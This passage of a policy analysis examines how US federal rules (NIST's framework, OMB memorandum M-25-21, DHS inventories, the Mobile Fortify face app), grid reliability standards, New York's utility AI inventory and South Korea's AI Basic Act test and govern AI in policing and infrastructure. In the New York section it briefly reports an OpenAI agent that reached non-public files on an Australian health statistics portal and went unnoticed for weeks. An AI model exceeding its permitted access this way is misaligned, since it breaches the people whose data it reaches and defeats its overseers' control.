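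The OECD's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), an entry in a database of AI policies, describes the framework as voluntary and non-binding. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) divides risk management into four functions with a total of 72 desired outcomes. Under "govern", an organisation sets policies and assigns responsibilities, for example by naming who may lower the match threshold of a face search. Under "map", it describes the use and the people it could harm. Under "measure", it tests the system, and under "manage", it decides whether to accept the risks, reduce them or stop.

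An online playbook suggests actions for each outcome. One outcome, Measure 2.5, is that the organisation has shown its system to be valid and reliable, and has documented how far the results apply outside the conditions in which the developer built it. A police force that followed this item for its face search might state in writing that it ran 2,000 searches with frontal photographs at a threshold of 0.80, missed 12% of the people who were in the database, wrongly matched 0.3% of those who were not, and has not tested stills from shop cameras.

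That is more than most vendors' brochures provide. But a police force can complete the item whatever its error rates are, and can keep searching with the kind of stills it has not tested. NIST sets no passing scores and issues no certificates for the framework, so a vendor's claim of compliance is only its own opinion or a consultant's.

NIST is revising the framework. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The framework's item on evaluating bias might survive in some form, because a tester can read it simply as a question about unequal error rates.

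### High-impact AI in federal policy

Federal agencies have to follow memorandum M-25-21, which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued on 3 April 2025 to replace a memorandum from the Biden administration. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), to give its full title, orders agencies to adopt AI faster and also to control the risks of "high-impact AI". An AI use is high-impact if its output serves as a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on any of the following:

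- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, credit, employment and similar programmes
- access to critical government services
- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets, including classified information

OMB also lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact. Police uses on the list include identifying suspects, matching faces or fingerprints, forecasting crime, tracking vehicles over time in public spaces, detecting weapons and assessing the risk that individuals pose. The list would cover the Dutch crime forecasts and the French weapon detection if a federal agency ran them.

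For infrastructure, the list covers safety-critical functions, traffic control and other systems that control physical transit. The grid assistant would probably qualify if a federal operator such as the Bonneville Power Administration used it. The memorandum does not bind private utilities or state and local police.

It also excludes national security systems, and intelligence agencies do not have to follow its risk practices. Parts of the FBI belong to the intelligence community, so the same face search could be exempt in one FBI office and covered in another.

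### The seven minimum practices

For each high-impact use, an agency must do seven things:

1. Test the system before deployment, in a way that reflects the results it expects in the real world.
2. Complete an AI impact assessment, which covers the purpose and expected benefit, the quality of the data, the effects on privacy and civil rights, the costs and the dates for reassessment.
3. Monitor the system in use for declining performance, security problems and violations of rights.
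4. Train the operators to interpret the output of that particular system.
5. Provide human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable.
6. Give people affected by a decision a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.
7. Let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate.

Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the impact assessment, and the official who accepts the risk must sign it. An agency that cannot inspect the internals of a vendor's model must still test it. The agency can send queries and observe the outputs, or give the vendor test data and obtain the results.

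The memorandum sets no maximum error rate. An agency could test a face search at a threshold that wrongly matches 10% of people who are not in the database, record the figure, and have an official sign off on it. Agencies also do not have to tell people that software picked them out, which weakens the right of appeal.

Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that they had put the practices in place. After that, they had to "safely discontinue" any high-impact use that did not comply.

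### Waivers and other exemptions

An agency can avoid some or all of the practices in three ways.

| Exemption | Condition | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Finding that a presumed use is not high-impact | The use does not meet the definition | An agency official, who must notify the chief AI officer in writing |
| Waiver | A practice would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations | The chief AI officer, who cannot delegate the decision |
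| Pilot | Limited scale and duration, with a chance to opt out when possible | The chief AI officer |

Every agency has a chief AI officer, whose job includes both promoting AI and overseeing its risks. The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days of granting it and recertify it every year. As far as law and government policy allow, the agency must publish a summary, with reasons, of each waiver and of each finding that a use presumed to be high-impact is not.

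OMB had apparently not replaced the memorandum by late 2026, but other agencies have interpreted it narrowly or loosened their own rules. In August, the federal personnel office advised that AI which helps evaluate job applicants is probably not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). In October, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) issued a policy that lets its chief AI officer waive any requirement in the department's own AI directive, including the list of prohibited uses, according to FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026). An internal policy should not release DHS from OMB's conditions, but the department's own prohibitions are no longer certain to hold.

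### What the inventories show

Most agencies must publish an annual inventory of their AI uses. The 2025 inventories list 3,611 uses, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The agencies classified 445 of them, or 12%, as high-impact. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* attributes 215 of these, nearly half, to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The Department of the Interior's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use Case Inventory* states that the department has no high-impact uses.

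*Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), a study by the think tank Brookings, found that agencies' entries for over 85% of the high-impact systems in use lacked some of the required information about safeguards. A safeguard may exist even if its field is empty, and many agencies had filed their entries before the April deadline, but outsiders have little other information.

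Agencies also reclassified systems. The Brookings study matched entries from 2024 and 2025 and found that 175 of the uses covered by the Biden administration's rules were still classified as high-impact, while 32 were not. Nine of those 32 were law enforcement uses at the Justice Department, including some that help sort threats reported to FBI field offices. In more than half the cases, the agency's reason was that the AI was not "the principal basis" for a decision, but the wording in OMB's definition is "a principal basis", which allows for more than one.

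FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* counted 110 uses that agencies had presumed to be high-impact and then decided were not, but gave no total for waivers. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's rules, told FedScoop that it can be very hard to tell whether a system is a principal basis for a decision. She thinks it would be easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision process. Her test would cover many harmless tools, but it would give agencies less room to argue about which systems count.

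DHS made heavy use of these findings. Law enforcement was its most common use of AI in 2025, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). In January 2026, DHS listed 51 active uses as high-impact and exempted another 46 that it had presumed to be high-impact, as FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* reported. One of the 46 is ELITE, a Palantir tool that helps immigration officers find leads for enforcement. DHS argued that the tool only produces addresses in a standard format. This is accurate, but an officer may well use an address to decide where to go.

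DHS revised its inventory in July, months after the deadline. It filled in most of the missing safeguards, but FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* describes some odd changes. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) removed the high-impact label from an identity tool for travellers without giving a reason, and deleted the safeguards it had listed. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) reclassified a tool that reads number plates as a pilot, although DHS said it had been operational since September 2025. Pilots are exempt from the minimum practices, so the change may have spared ICE from having to switch the tool off.

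ICE also retired its "Hurricane Score", which since 2019 had rated, from one to five, how likely people were to evade the authorities while their immigration cases were pending. DHS did not explain why, so outsiders cannot tell whether the new rules influenced the decision.

### The Government Accountability Office

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. It examines a few subjects at a time and makes recommendations but, like the Dutch Court of Audit, it cannot order an agency to stop using a system. In 2023, it reported that most agencies' AI inventories were incomplete or inaccurate. The same year, it found that federal law enforcement agencies had run about 60,000 searches with outside face recognition services before requiring any training for the staff who used them.

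GAO's recent work deals more with rules and paperwork than with error rates. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) found that OMB's guidance did not fully address the main privacy risks of AI. GAO's *Information Security* still lists both of the report's recommendations to OMB as open, including one to give examples of known privacy risks. In May, GAO found that the Small Business Administration had not consistently disclosed its AI uses (ExecutiveGov's *GAO Says SBA Did Not Consistently Report AI Use Cases*). When an agency leaves a system out of its inventory, any missing safeguards also go unreported.

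### Mobile Fortify

ICE officers use an app called Mobile Fortify to identify people in the street. They photograph a face, fingerprints or an identity document with a phone. The app sends the data to CBP, whose software compares it with government records and returns possible matches with biographical details. NEC supplies the technology to CBP.

The department's databases hold more than 1.2 billion face images, according to Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026). If each comparison independently had a one-in-a-billion chance of a false match, a search of all these images would still return at least one wrong person about 70% of the time. The app may search only some of the images, and its real error rate is not public. NEC's software did well in the British street tests, but those used at most about 178,000 photographs.

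DHS's *Mobile Fortify*, the ICE entry in the January 2026 inventory, classifies the app as high-impact and gives 20 May 2025 as the date it became operational. Eight months later, ICE described all of the following as still in progress:

- testing before deployment
- the impact assessment and its independent review
- monitoring and operator training
- the fail-safe, the appeal process and user feedback

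ICE had not yet missed the April deadline. OMB's one-year grace period had allowed it to start using a new system before assessing it.

The entry also states that ICE "did not train, test, or evaluate" the models, because they belong to CBP. This is a poor excuse, since ICE could have photographed a few hundred volunteers, some in the databases and some not, in ordinary street conditions and counted the mistakes. OMB's rules provide for this kind of test when an agency has no access to the model.

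Privacy law requires a separate assessment. According to a coalition letter published by the privacy group EPIC (2025), ICE never did a privacy impact assessment specifically for the app, although an internal analysis had concluded that one was required. Biometric Update points out that the inventory does not describe how the app's results feed into other DHS systems, so a wrong match could affect someone's travel long after the officer has let them go.

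Cox (2026), in *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces*, reports that ICE plans to give a face recognition app for checking immigration status to potentially more than a thousand other agencies. M-25-21 would still bind ICE, but not the local police officers who use the app and decide how to act on its results.

### The separate security authorisation

The Mobile Fortify entry records that the app has an authorisation to operate, which every federal information system needs under OMB Circular A-130. Staff first classify the system by how much damage a breach could cause. They then select security controls from a NIST catalogue, SP 800-53, and put them in place. Assessors check whether the controls work. A senior official then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and can refuse authorisation if it is not. The agency must keep monitoring the controls after approval.

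The controls cover matters such as passwords, encryption, logs and backups, so an assessor can approve a face search system that keeps its data safe but often misidentifies people. OMB states that accepting the risks of an AI use is a separate process that does not replace the security authorisation. The security authorisation does not replace that process either.

The catalogue predates much of today's AI, so NIST is writing overlays for AI. An overlay selects controls from the catalogue and adapts them to one kind of technology. In August 2025, NIST proposed five overlays, covering generative AI, predictive AI, single AI agents, groups of agents and AI developers, and it scheduled an update on them for a workshop in January 2026. The overlay for predictive AI would be the most relevant to a face search. It could specify, for instance, who may replace the model or change its threshold, and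 which changes the system must log. Such controls would make it harder to lower the threshold without anyone noticing, but they would not determine which threshold is right.

### NIST's face recognition tests

NIST also directly measures the performance of face recognition software. Developers from any country can submit an algorithm as a compiled program. NIST runs it on its own computers with visa, police custody and other photographs that the developers have never seen, so they cannot train their software on the test images.

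One series of NIST tests compares pairs of photographs, as a passport gate does. Another searches databases of up to about 12 million people, as the police do, and measures how often the software misses someone who is in the database and how often it returns a match for someone who isn't. NIST also reports the software's speed and how its results differ between demographic groups. In a 2019 study of nearly 200 algorithms, NIST found that searches of US custody photographs tended to produce the most false positives for Black women. The British laboratory found the same pattern in Cognitec's software six years later.

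Participation in NIST's tests is voluntary, and NIST publishes the results without assigning a pass or fail. The submitted algorithm may differ from the product on sale. NIST does not test an agency's own cameras, the match threshold it chooses or the officers who review the matches. The British police forces knew that their software had done well in NIST's tests, but they also paid for a test on their own streets.

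Some states have used these measurements to set minimum standards for the algorithms police use. Since July 2022, Virginia has allowed its police to use face recognition only if NIST has evaluated the algorithm. The algorithm must have achieved at least 98% true positives on one or more relevant sets of test images, with minimal differences in performance by race, skin tone, ethnicity or gender. Vendors must submit new NIST results every year.

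Virginia's requirement is a real outside check, but the 98% measures only the share of people in the database that the software finds, and the law sets no limit on false positives. In the invented example used to explain thresholds, the software finds 98% of people in the database at a threshold of 0.60, but it also wrongly matches 10% of people who are not in it. At 0.80, it wrongly matches only 0.3% but finds 88%, so it would fail the requirement. The phrase "one or more" also lets a vendor rely on the set of images that gives its best result. Virginia could solve both problems by specifying the false positive rate at which the software must reach 98% and naming the set of images.

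Washington State took another approach in 2020. It requires vendors to give outsiders a technical means of testing the product agencies actually use, but does not set a pass mark.

### Should agencies approve their own systems?

Critics of the federal arrangement object that the agency that wants a system also classifies it, tests it, reviews the test and accepts the risk for the public. The independent reviewer works for the same agency head as the people who bought the system. New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* argues that DHS tends to define the effects of its systems narrowly, which reduces scrutiny. In 2024, the department classified 33% of its AI uses as affecting safety or rights, then downgraded several immigration tools.

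The usual reply is that agencies know best how a system is used and answer for the consequences. OMB encourages them to leave the decision to officials responsible for the results of the work. This argument has some merit. An outside laboratory would not know how ICE officers behave when the app returns two names, and the French trial showed how much depends on conditions that only the user can see. An official's signature also lets Congress identify someone to question.

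The agency that knew how Mobile Fortify was used had not evaluated its models. OMB states that its memorandum creates no rights for the public, so someone detained because of a false match cannot sue under it over a missing test, though other laws may help. The main penalty for missing the deadline was supposed to be that the agency had to stop using the system. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, asked what had been happening between April and July with the DHS systems whose safeguards were still undocumented. DHS did not respond to FedScoop's request for comment.

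A sensible compromise would let the agency decide about risk but have someone else do the measurement. A bill in Congress, the Facial Recognition Act of 2025, would do part of this. According to Legis1, it would require law enforcement agencies that use facial recognition to undergo annual NIST tests for accuracy and bias. Agencies would still choose their thresholds, but they could no longer say indefinitely that testing is in progress.

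### What a federal face search must pass

If FBI agents want a new system that can identify a suspect from a shop camera still, they need the following approvals and documents.

| Step | Who decides | Role of the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy impact assessment | The agency's privacy officials | None prescribed |
| Security authorisation | A senior agency official | None |
| Classification as high-impact | The agency, with its chief AI officer | None |
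| Test before deployment | The agency | Measured, with no set limit |
| AI impact assessment | An internal reviewer, then the official who accepts the risk | That official judges whether it is acceptable |

The FBI must also train the users, monitor the system and list it in the public inventory. In most searches, a match should count as a principal basis for a decision, because without it the detectives would have no reason to look at that person. The FBI might argue that a match is only a lead. OMB also states that a use can be high-impact even if a human oversees the decision. But the FBI itself decides whether its use is high-impact. It normally has to publish a summary of its reasons, but nobody outside the agency has to approve them.

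M-25-21 does not require agencies to get a judge's approval for a search or to use an algorithm that NIST has tested. County sheriffs in Virginia must meet a stricter accuracy rule than the FBI.

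## AI in US power, water and transport systems

No US federal rule requires anyone to certify the grid assistant as an AI system. OMB's memorandum on high-impact AI binds only federal agencies, and private companies, cities and cooperatives run most of the American grid. Congress has not passed a general AI law like the EU's. It regulates infrastructure sector by sector, mainly for security and reliable service, so an AI component usually must meet the same rules as any other software in the control room.

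### Mandatory standards for the grid

The strictest of these rules cover the high-voltage grid. Under section 215 of the Federal Power Act, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-profit body, writes reliability standards. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them and can order new ones. Approved standards bind the companies that own and operate the grid.

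The Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards deal with cybersecurity. FERC approved the first eight in January 2008. It calls the standards "results-based", meaning that each company chooses the technology and methods it uses to comply. A post on Energy Central, a website for the power industry, points out that NERC drafted almost all of them before generative AI became important, so they neither permit nor forbid it.

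Whether the standards cover the grid assistant depends mainly on whether it is a "BES Cyber System" (BES stands for bulk electric system). Davis Wright Tremaine's *FERC Moves To Bolster Cybersecurity* (2025) quotes NERC's definition, which covers one or more cyber assets that a company groups together to perform a reliability task. Under NERC's rules, a device is such an asset if its failure or misuse could harm the grid within 15 minutes. The part of the assistant that recommends switching actions probably qualifies, because an operator may act on its advice immediately, while the part that forecasts tomorrow's load probably does not. The company makes the initial classification, which an auditor may later dispute.

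The company must also rate each system as high, medium or low impact. The main control room of a large grid operator is normally rated high impact, the level with the most requirements. Some requirements still apply to an assistant that falls outside the definition if it runs on the same protected network or holds confidential network plans.

| Standard | Subject | What an auditor could ask about the grid assistant |
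|---|---|---|
| CIP-002 | Impact ratings | How did the company rate the assistant, and why? |
| CIP-004 | Staff and access | Who can log in, and how soon do departing engineers lose access? |
| CIP-005 | Network boundaries | Can the vendor connect from outside? |
| CIP-007 | Security settings, patches and logs | Does the system record failed logins? |
| CIP-010 | Changes and vulnerabilities | Who approved the last update? |
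| CIP-011 | Protection of information | Does the assistant send network plans to the vendor? |
| CIP-013 | Suppliers | Does the vendor have to report security flaws? |

None of these questions is about the size of the forecast error. CIP-010 comes closest, because it requires companies to test changes to high-impact systems before they go live. But the test only has to show that the change does not weaken the security controls, so an update that doubled the assistant's error on hot days could pass.

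Other NERC standards require companies that run the grid to keep the network within its limits, assess its condition at least every 30 minutes, and have a procedure for judging the quality of the analysis behind those assessments. Their control-room operators must hold a NERC certificate. The company is therefore responsible for a bad switching decision even if software recommended it, which is a good reason to test the software. But NERC does not require companies to measure how often the software makes unsafe recommendations, and the software does not need a certificate as operators do.

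### Audits, penalties and AI tools

Six regional bodies carry out most of the audits on NERC's behalf, and they visit the main grid operators at least every three years. FERC's staff lead a few audits themselves. According to Industrial Defender's *FERC's 2025 Lessons Learned*, they request data, visit sites, interview staff at several levels and watch the equipment in operation.

According to Akin Gump's *FERC Staff Provides Lessons Learned from Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard Audits*, the penalty for a violation found in an audit depends on how serious the risk was. The legal maximum is more than $1 million per day for each violation, which makes these audits much more powerful than the Dutch Court of Audit's. However, neither NERC nor FERC approves a control-room product before a company starts using it.

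In the audits they led in the 2026 financial year, FERC's staff found that companies were increasingly using AI tools inside networks that the CIP standards protect. This account comes from *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings*, a summary of the staff's 13 October report by Ampyx Cyber, a consultancy. The staff called the tools "super intelligence" tools, but their examples were ChatGPT, Google Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot. Companies generally had the tools under control but differed in how they managed access.

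FERC's staff tied this finding to the parts of CIP-004 on granting, reviewing and withdrawing access. They treated an AI tool much like an outside contractor who might see confidential plans. That is a sensible start for a security audit, but it doesn't address whether the tool gives good advice. The audits are confidential and covered several companies rather than the whole industry, so the report cannot show how common these tools are across it.

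Another finding in the same report may matter more for the grid assistant, though it was not about AI. In two cases, a parent company or contractor controlled several companies' power plants from a single control centre. Each company rated its own systems as low impact, but together the systems met the criteria for medium impact. The same problem could arise if one vendor supplied an assistant to ten small operators, each rated low impact, because a faulty update could affect all ten at once.

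CIP-010 can also miss updates to AI models. Under this standard, a company keeps a baseline of each system's software versions, open ports, security patches and similar details. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Control and NERC CIP* explains that a vendor can replace the model behind a product without changing anything in the baseline, so the grid company would not have to file a change request.

Ampyx lists changes that should make a company reconsider its approval of an AI tool, including a new model version, a new data connection, and permission to act where the tool previously only gave advice. For a new model version, the company would keep the model's identifier, the date, the release notes, the results of its own validation, and its decision on whether to return to the old version. Ampyx sells advice to utilities, and FERC has not adopted the list, but an operator that followed it would at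 least know when to repeat its robustness tests.

NERC has begun to look at some of these gaps. Buchanan's presentation *Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) Roadmap* (2026) includes AI and cloud services among the risks against which NERC is checking its standards. NERC is also exploring a separate "100-series" of CIP standards for cloud and third-party systems, according to Morgan Lewis' *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026). FERC has also ordered new standards for data centres, but its *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) deals with the risks they pose as large consumers of electricity and does not cover AI that helps to run the grid.

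### Outside the strict rules

NERC's standards generally apply to equipment at 100 kilovolts or above, which leaves most local distribution networks to the states. Within the high-voltage grid, low-impact systems have fewer requirements. In a roadmap quoted by the American Public Power Association, NERC calls it a security risk that a growing portion of operational technology (the computers and devices that control physical equipment) lies outside the standards for medium- and high-impact systems.

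Incident reports will not contain much information about AI errors either. NERC received only one report of a qualifying cybersecurity incident for 2025, according to RTO Insider's *CIP*. Even a disastrous forecast from the assistant does not count as a cybersecurity incident if nobody has tampered with it.

Water systems face lighter rules. Federal law requires those that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks every five years, including risks to their computers. They must certify to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that they have done so, but do not have to submit the assessment. In 2023 the EPA told states to include cybersecurity in their regular inspections of water systems, but it withdrew the instruction that October after several states sued.

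Transport has both cybersecurity rules and safety certification. Since 2021, pipelines and railways have been subject to federal cybersecurity directives similar in purpose to the CIP standards. A railway must also submit a safety plan and obtain certification from the Federal Railroad Administration before using positive train control, which automatically stops a train before certain accidents. The safety plan would have to cover any AI component in that system. Software that only advises a dispatcher would not normally need certification, even if dispatchers followed its advice nearly every time.

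### Voluntary guidance

NIST has proposed guidance that would deal more directly with how the assistant actually performs. On 7 April 2026 it published a concept note for a version of its AI Risk Management Framework adapted to critical infrastructure, known as a profile. The note, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), gives examples of suitable systems. One is a monitoring system whose operator checks whether conditions have moved outside the range in which the system was verified. Another is an optimisation system whose performance declines gradually in difficult conditions and which alerts its human supervisors.

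An operator that followed this approach would write its requirements for the assistant into the purchase contract. It might require the vendor to show test results for temperatures up to 38 °C and to make the assistant stop giving recommendations above that temperature. The profile is also meant to cover older equipment, fail-safe operation and resistance to deliberate manipulation, but NIST had apparently not published a draft of it by early December 2026. The note is about two pages of aims and examples, with no test methods or pass marks.

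*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) is further along but narrower. It covers protecting AI systems, using AI for cyber defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. Its advice follows the six functions of NIST's general cybersecurity framework (govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover). NIST released the preliminary draft in December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026.

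A grid operator that used the profile would add the assistant's model, training data and data feeds to the list of things it protects. Its plan for recovering from an attack would include restoring a clean copy of the model, since restarting the server would not fix a poisoned model. Many operators already organise their security around the six functions, so they could adopt the profile without starting again.

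In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies from several countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The agencies advise operators to understand the particular risks of AI, decide whether a use is justified, set up governance and testing, and keep human oversight and fail-safes. They also advise against letting language models make safety decisions in operational technology.

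This guidance would affect a purchase at an earlier stage than the two NIST documents would. Before comparing vendors, the operator would ask whether a conventional forecasting program could do the job. If it still chose the AI assistant, it would keep the software away from the circuit breaker controls and regularly practise running the grid without it, because staff who have relied on an assistant for three years may be slow at the work when the assistant fails.

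No auditor checks whether an operator follows any of these documents, unless a contract or a state regulator requires it.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump's order on advanced AI, signed on 2 June 2026, mentions both testing and critical infrastructure but does not create a certification scheme. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and other bodies were to develop classified benchmarks of what AI models can do in cyberattack and cyberdefence. A model that is capable enough becomes a "covered frontier model", a term the order left agencies to define by 1 August.

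The order then asks developers to let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, such as infrastructure companies. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing. But a legal commentary on Mondaq suggests developers may find it hard to refuse, because refusal could harm their reputation and attract national security scrutiny. The administration has also used stronger means, requiring Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service.

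The tests assess whether the model could be used for attack or defense. They would show, for example, whether it can find flaws in a utility's software, but not whether a grid assistant built on it forecasts load correctly in a heatwave. An assistant that uses an ordinary forecasting model would fall far below the threshold for review.

Utilities could still benefit from the order, which sets up a clearinghouse for information about software flaws. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* predicts that it will coordinate AI-assisted scanning, confirm the findings and manage the distribution of patches to sectors including utilities. Agencies had until 2 July to form the clearinghouse. A week later, the Congressional Research Service still discussed it as a plan and noted that the Treasury, the lead agency, had not specifically requested money for it in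 the 2027 budget. Outsiders also cannot easily judge how far the testing has progressed, because the benchmarks are classified.

### New York's inventory

State regulators have more direct power over local utilities than the White House does. On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission took a first step by ordering 12 electric, gas and water companies, including Con Edison and National Grid, to report all their uses of AI by 16 November. King (2026), in *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*, mentions facility inspections, outage modelling and customer service as common uses.

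An order by New York's utility commission in Case 26-M-0552, quoted in Ampyx Cyber's *New York Utility AI Inventory Order*, requires each utility to describe the system behind each use of AI, its purpose and how closely people supervise it. Utilities must submit this information and their internal rules for AI by the same date. The rules must include how they test systems before deployment and how staff can override them. The commission will review these rules in light of each utility's legal duty to provide safe and reliable service.

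If Con Edison used the grid assistant, it would therefore have to list the assistant and explain how it tests such software. It would not have to run a particular test or meet an error limit. But a company with no testing procedure would have to disclose that to its regulator, which is more than any federal rule requires.

At the session where the commission adopted the order, Dennis Dibari of its staff called the inventory "step zero" and said he would propose updates as new uses emerge. The commission's chair, Rory Christian, said companies would report twice a year, but the order requires only the two November filings.

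Updates to the inventory will be important. Ampyx gives the example of an OpenAI agent that got into non-public files on an Australian government health statistics portal in June 2026. OpenAI ran both the model and the test, but by its own account it did not notice for about eight weeks. A utility usually knows less about a vendor's agent than the developer does, so an inventory that was accurate in November could be wrong by December.

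Arizona's commission is at an earlier stage and has not ordered a compulsory inventory like New York's. Commissioner Lea Márquez Peterson opened an inquiry in March 2026 into how utilities use AI in areas such as forecasting, storm response and plant operations. The commission asked companies for information and scheduled a workshop for 21 October with four utilities and the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body.

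### Should testing be compulsory?

The history of the CIP standards supports the case for voluntary guidance. In July 2024, NERC asked FERC to approve changes that would make it easier to use virtualisation, a technique for running several virtual computers on one machine. FERC approved them in March 2026, and they take effect on 1 April 2028, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026). The process will have taken almost four years, and virtualisation was already an old technology when it began. If a detailed rule on language models took as long, the models it described would probably be out of use by the time it took effect.

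Mandatory rules can also discourage improvements. In a white paper on testing new technology in the field, NERC lists regulation among the obstacles to adopting it, and utilities have to weigh the risk of penalties. An operator might keep a poor forecasting program because it doesn't expect to be fined for software it has long used.

However, regulators can move faster when they consider a risk urgent. FERC ordered the data-centre standards on 16 July 2026 and gave NERC until 31 December to file them. NERC submitted its proposal in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). The drafting took months rather than years, although FERC still has to approve the proposal and companies will need time to comply.

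Differences between sectors are a good argument against a single AI test. Late trains, contaminated reservoirs and overloaded power lines require different measurements, and a small water company cannot afford the same assessment as Con Edison. Sector regulators could instead set their own tests. The International Society of Automation (2025) has proposed another approach, "bright-line criteria" that define acceptable uses of AI in industrial control systems. For example, a rule that no language model may operate a breaker would still apply when a vendor released a new version.

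The case for compulsory testing is strongest for the high-voltage grid, because one company's mistake can cut off power to neighbouring companies' customers. The company would not bear all of the resulting losses, so it has less reason to pay for thorough tests than the public would want. Voluntary guidance also mostly helps the operators who read it, and they are probably not the ones most likely to install an untested product.

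NERC could require a test without prescribing the technology. Before using software that recommends switching actions, an operator would test it on past heatwaves and equipment failures, check every recommendation with a conventional power-flow program, and give the results to its regional auditor. It would repeat the test each time the model changed. The operator could at first choose its own forecast metrics, but it would have to report the largest under-forecast as well as the average. After a few years, NERC would have enough results from different companies to set a pass mark.

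## South Korea's rules for high-impact AI

South Korea's parliament passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. The Act is a general AI law that applies to private companies in every sector, which the United States lacks. It puts extra duties on suppliers of "high-impact AI", a term that US federal policy also uses but defines differently. The Act encourages these suppliers to have their products assessed and certified, but does not require a certificate or permit. It also directs public bodies to favour products that have been assessed and certified.

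The Act leaves many details to a presidential decree, which the president signed the day before it took effect, according to Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act* (2026). The Ministry of Science and ICT, which enforces the Act, has added guidelines that narrow it considerably.

### From the statute to the guideline

A system is high-impact if it could significantly affect human life, safety or fundamental rights and is used in a listed area, according to the translation in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025). The listed areas include hiring, loans, medical devices and school assessment, and five others concern policing and infrastructure. The table compares these five with the ministry's guideline, as Park (2026) summarises it in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*.

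| Area in the Act | What the guideline covers |
|---|---|
| Energy supply | Fully automated electricity supply |
| Production of drinking water | Fully automated water supply |
| Nuclear materials and facilities | Certain nuclear facilities |
| Transport | Cars that drive themselves without a human (level 4 and above), self-navigating ships and aircraft, trains, and certain traffic systems |
| Biometric data in criminal investigations or arrests | Certain uses |

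To count as high-impact, an AI system must be used in a listed area and have a significant impact. Significance depends on how many people the system could harm, how badly and how often, what happens when it malfunctions, and how much humans really intervene. *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름* (정, 2026), a lawyer's guide, contrasts a hiring tool that corrects spelling in applications with one that ranks the applicants and so in effect decides who is rejected.

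Park, a law professor at Seoul National University, concludes that the guideline largely excludes systems that leave the decision to a human. The ministry said that few current uses qualify, apart from highly automated cars, and that the rules are aimed at future risks.

The ministry's restriction to full automation spares many companies paperwork for harmless tools, but it works poorly in a control room where operators accept nearly every recommendation. According to the lawyer's guide, naming a person as the approver is unlikely to be enough if that person simply copies the AI's ranking. The Act defines AI systems as having "various levels of autonomy", so the restriction comes from the ministry, and a court could interpret the Act more broadly.

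The only police use on the list is biometric analysis. A crime forecast like the one the Dutch police used would count as high-impact only under a general clause on judgements that significantly affect an individual's rights, and a forecast about districts probably would not meet that test. The Act does not ban any use of AI, so it has no equivalent of the EU's restrictions on live face recognition.

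### Police as protected users

Chambers' *A New Era for AI* explains that the Act excludes systems developed and used exclusively for national defence or security, as designated by presidential decree. The Act does not exempt the police as such. As in the EU, the exclusion could cover a face search by an intelligence agency but not one in an ordinary criminal investigation.

Another reason the police avoid most duties is that the Act regulates "AI business operators", which either develop and provide AI or use another company's AI to provide a product or service. According to Park, the ministry interprets the second group as mainly those who supply or resell AI, and treats the organisations that buy it as "users". Many lawyers had expected the group to include organisations that use AI in their own work. Park's example is hiring software, but the same reasoning applies to a police face search.

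| Party | Under the EU AI Act | Under the ministry's guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor that develops the software | Provider, with the most duties | Operator, with duties |
| Company that resells it unchanged | Distributor, with lighter duties | Operator, with duties |
| Police force | Deployer, with duties | User, which operators must protect |
| Person the software picks out | Affected person, whom the Act protects | Protected only through the impact assessment |

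The vendor must therefore have a plan to protect the police who use its product, but the police are not required to have one for the person they question. Park compares AI with pollution, which harms people whether or not they bought the product that caused it.

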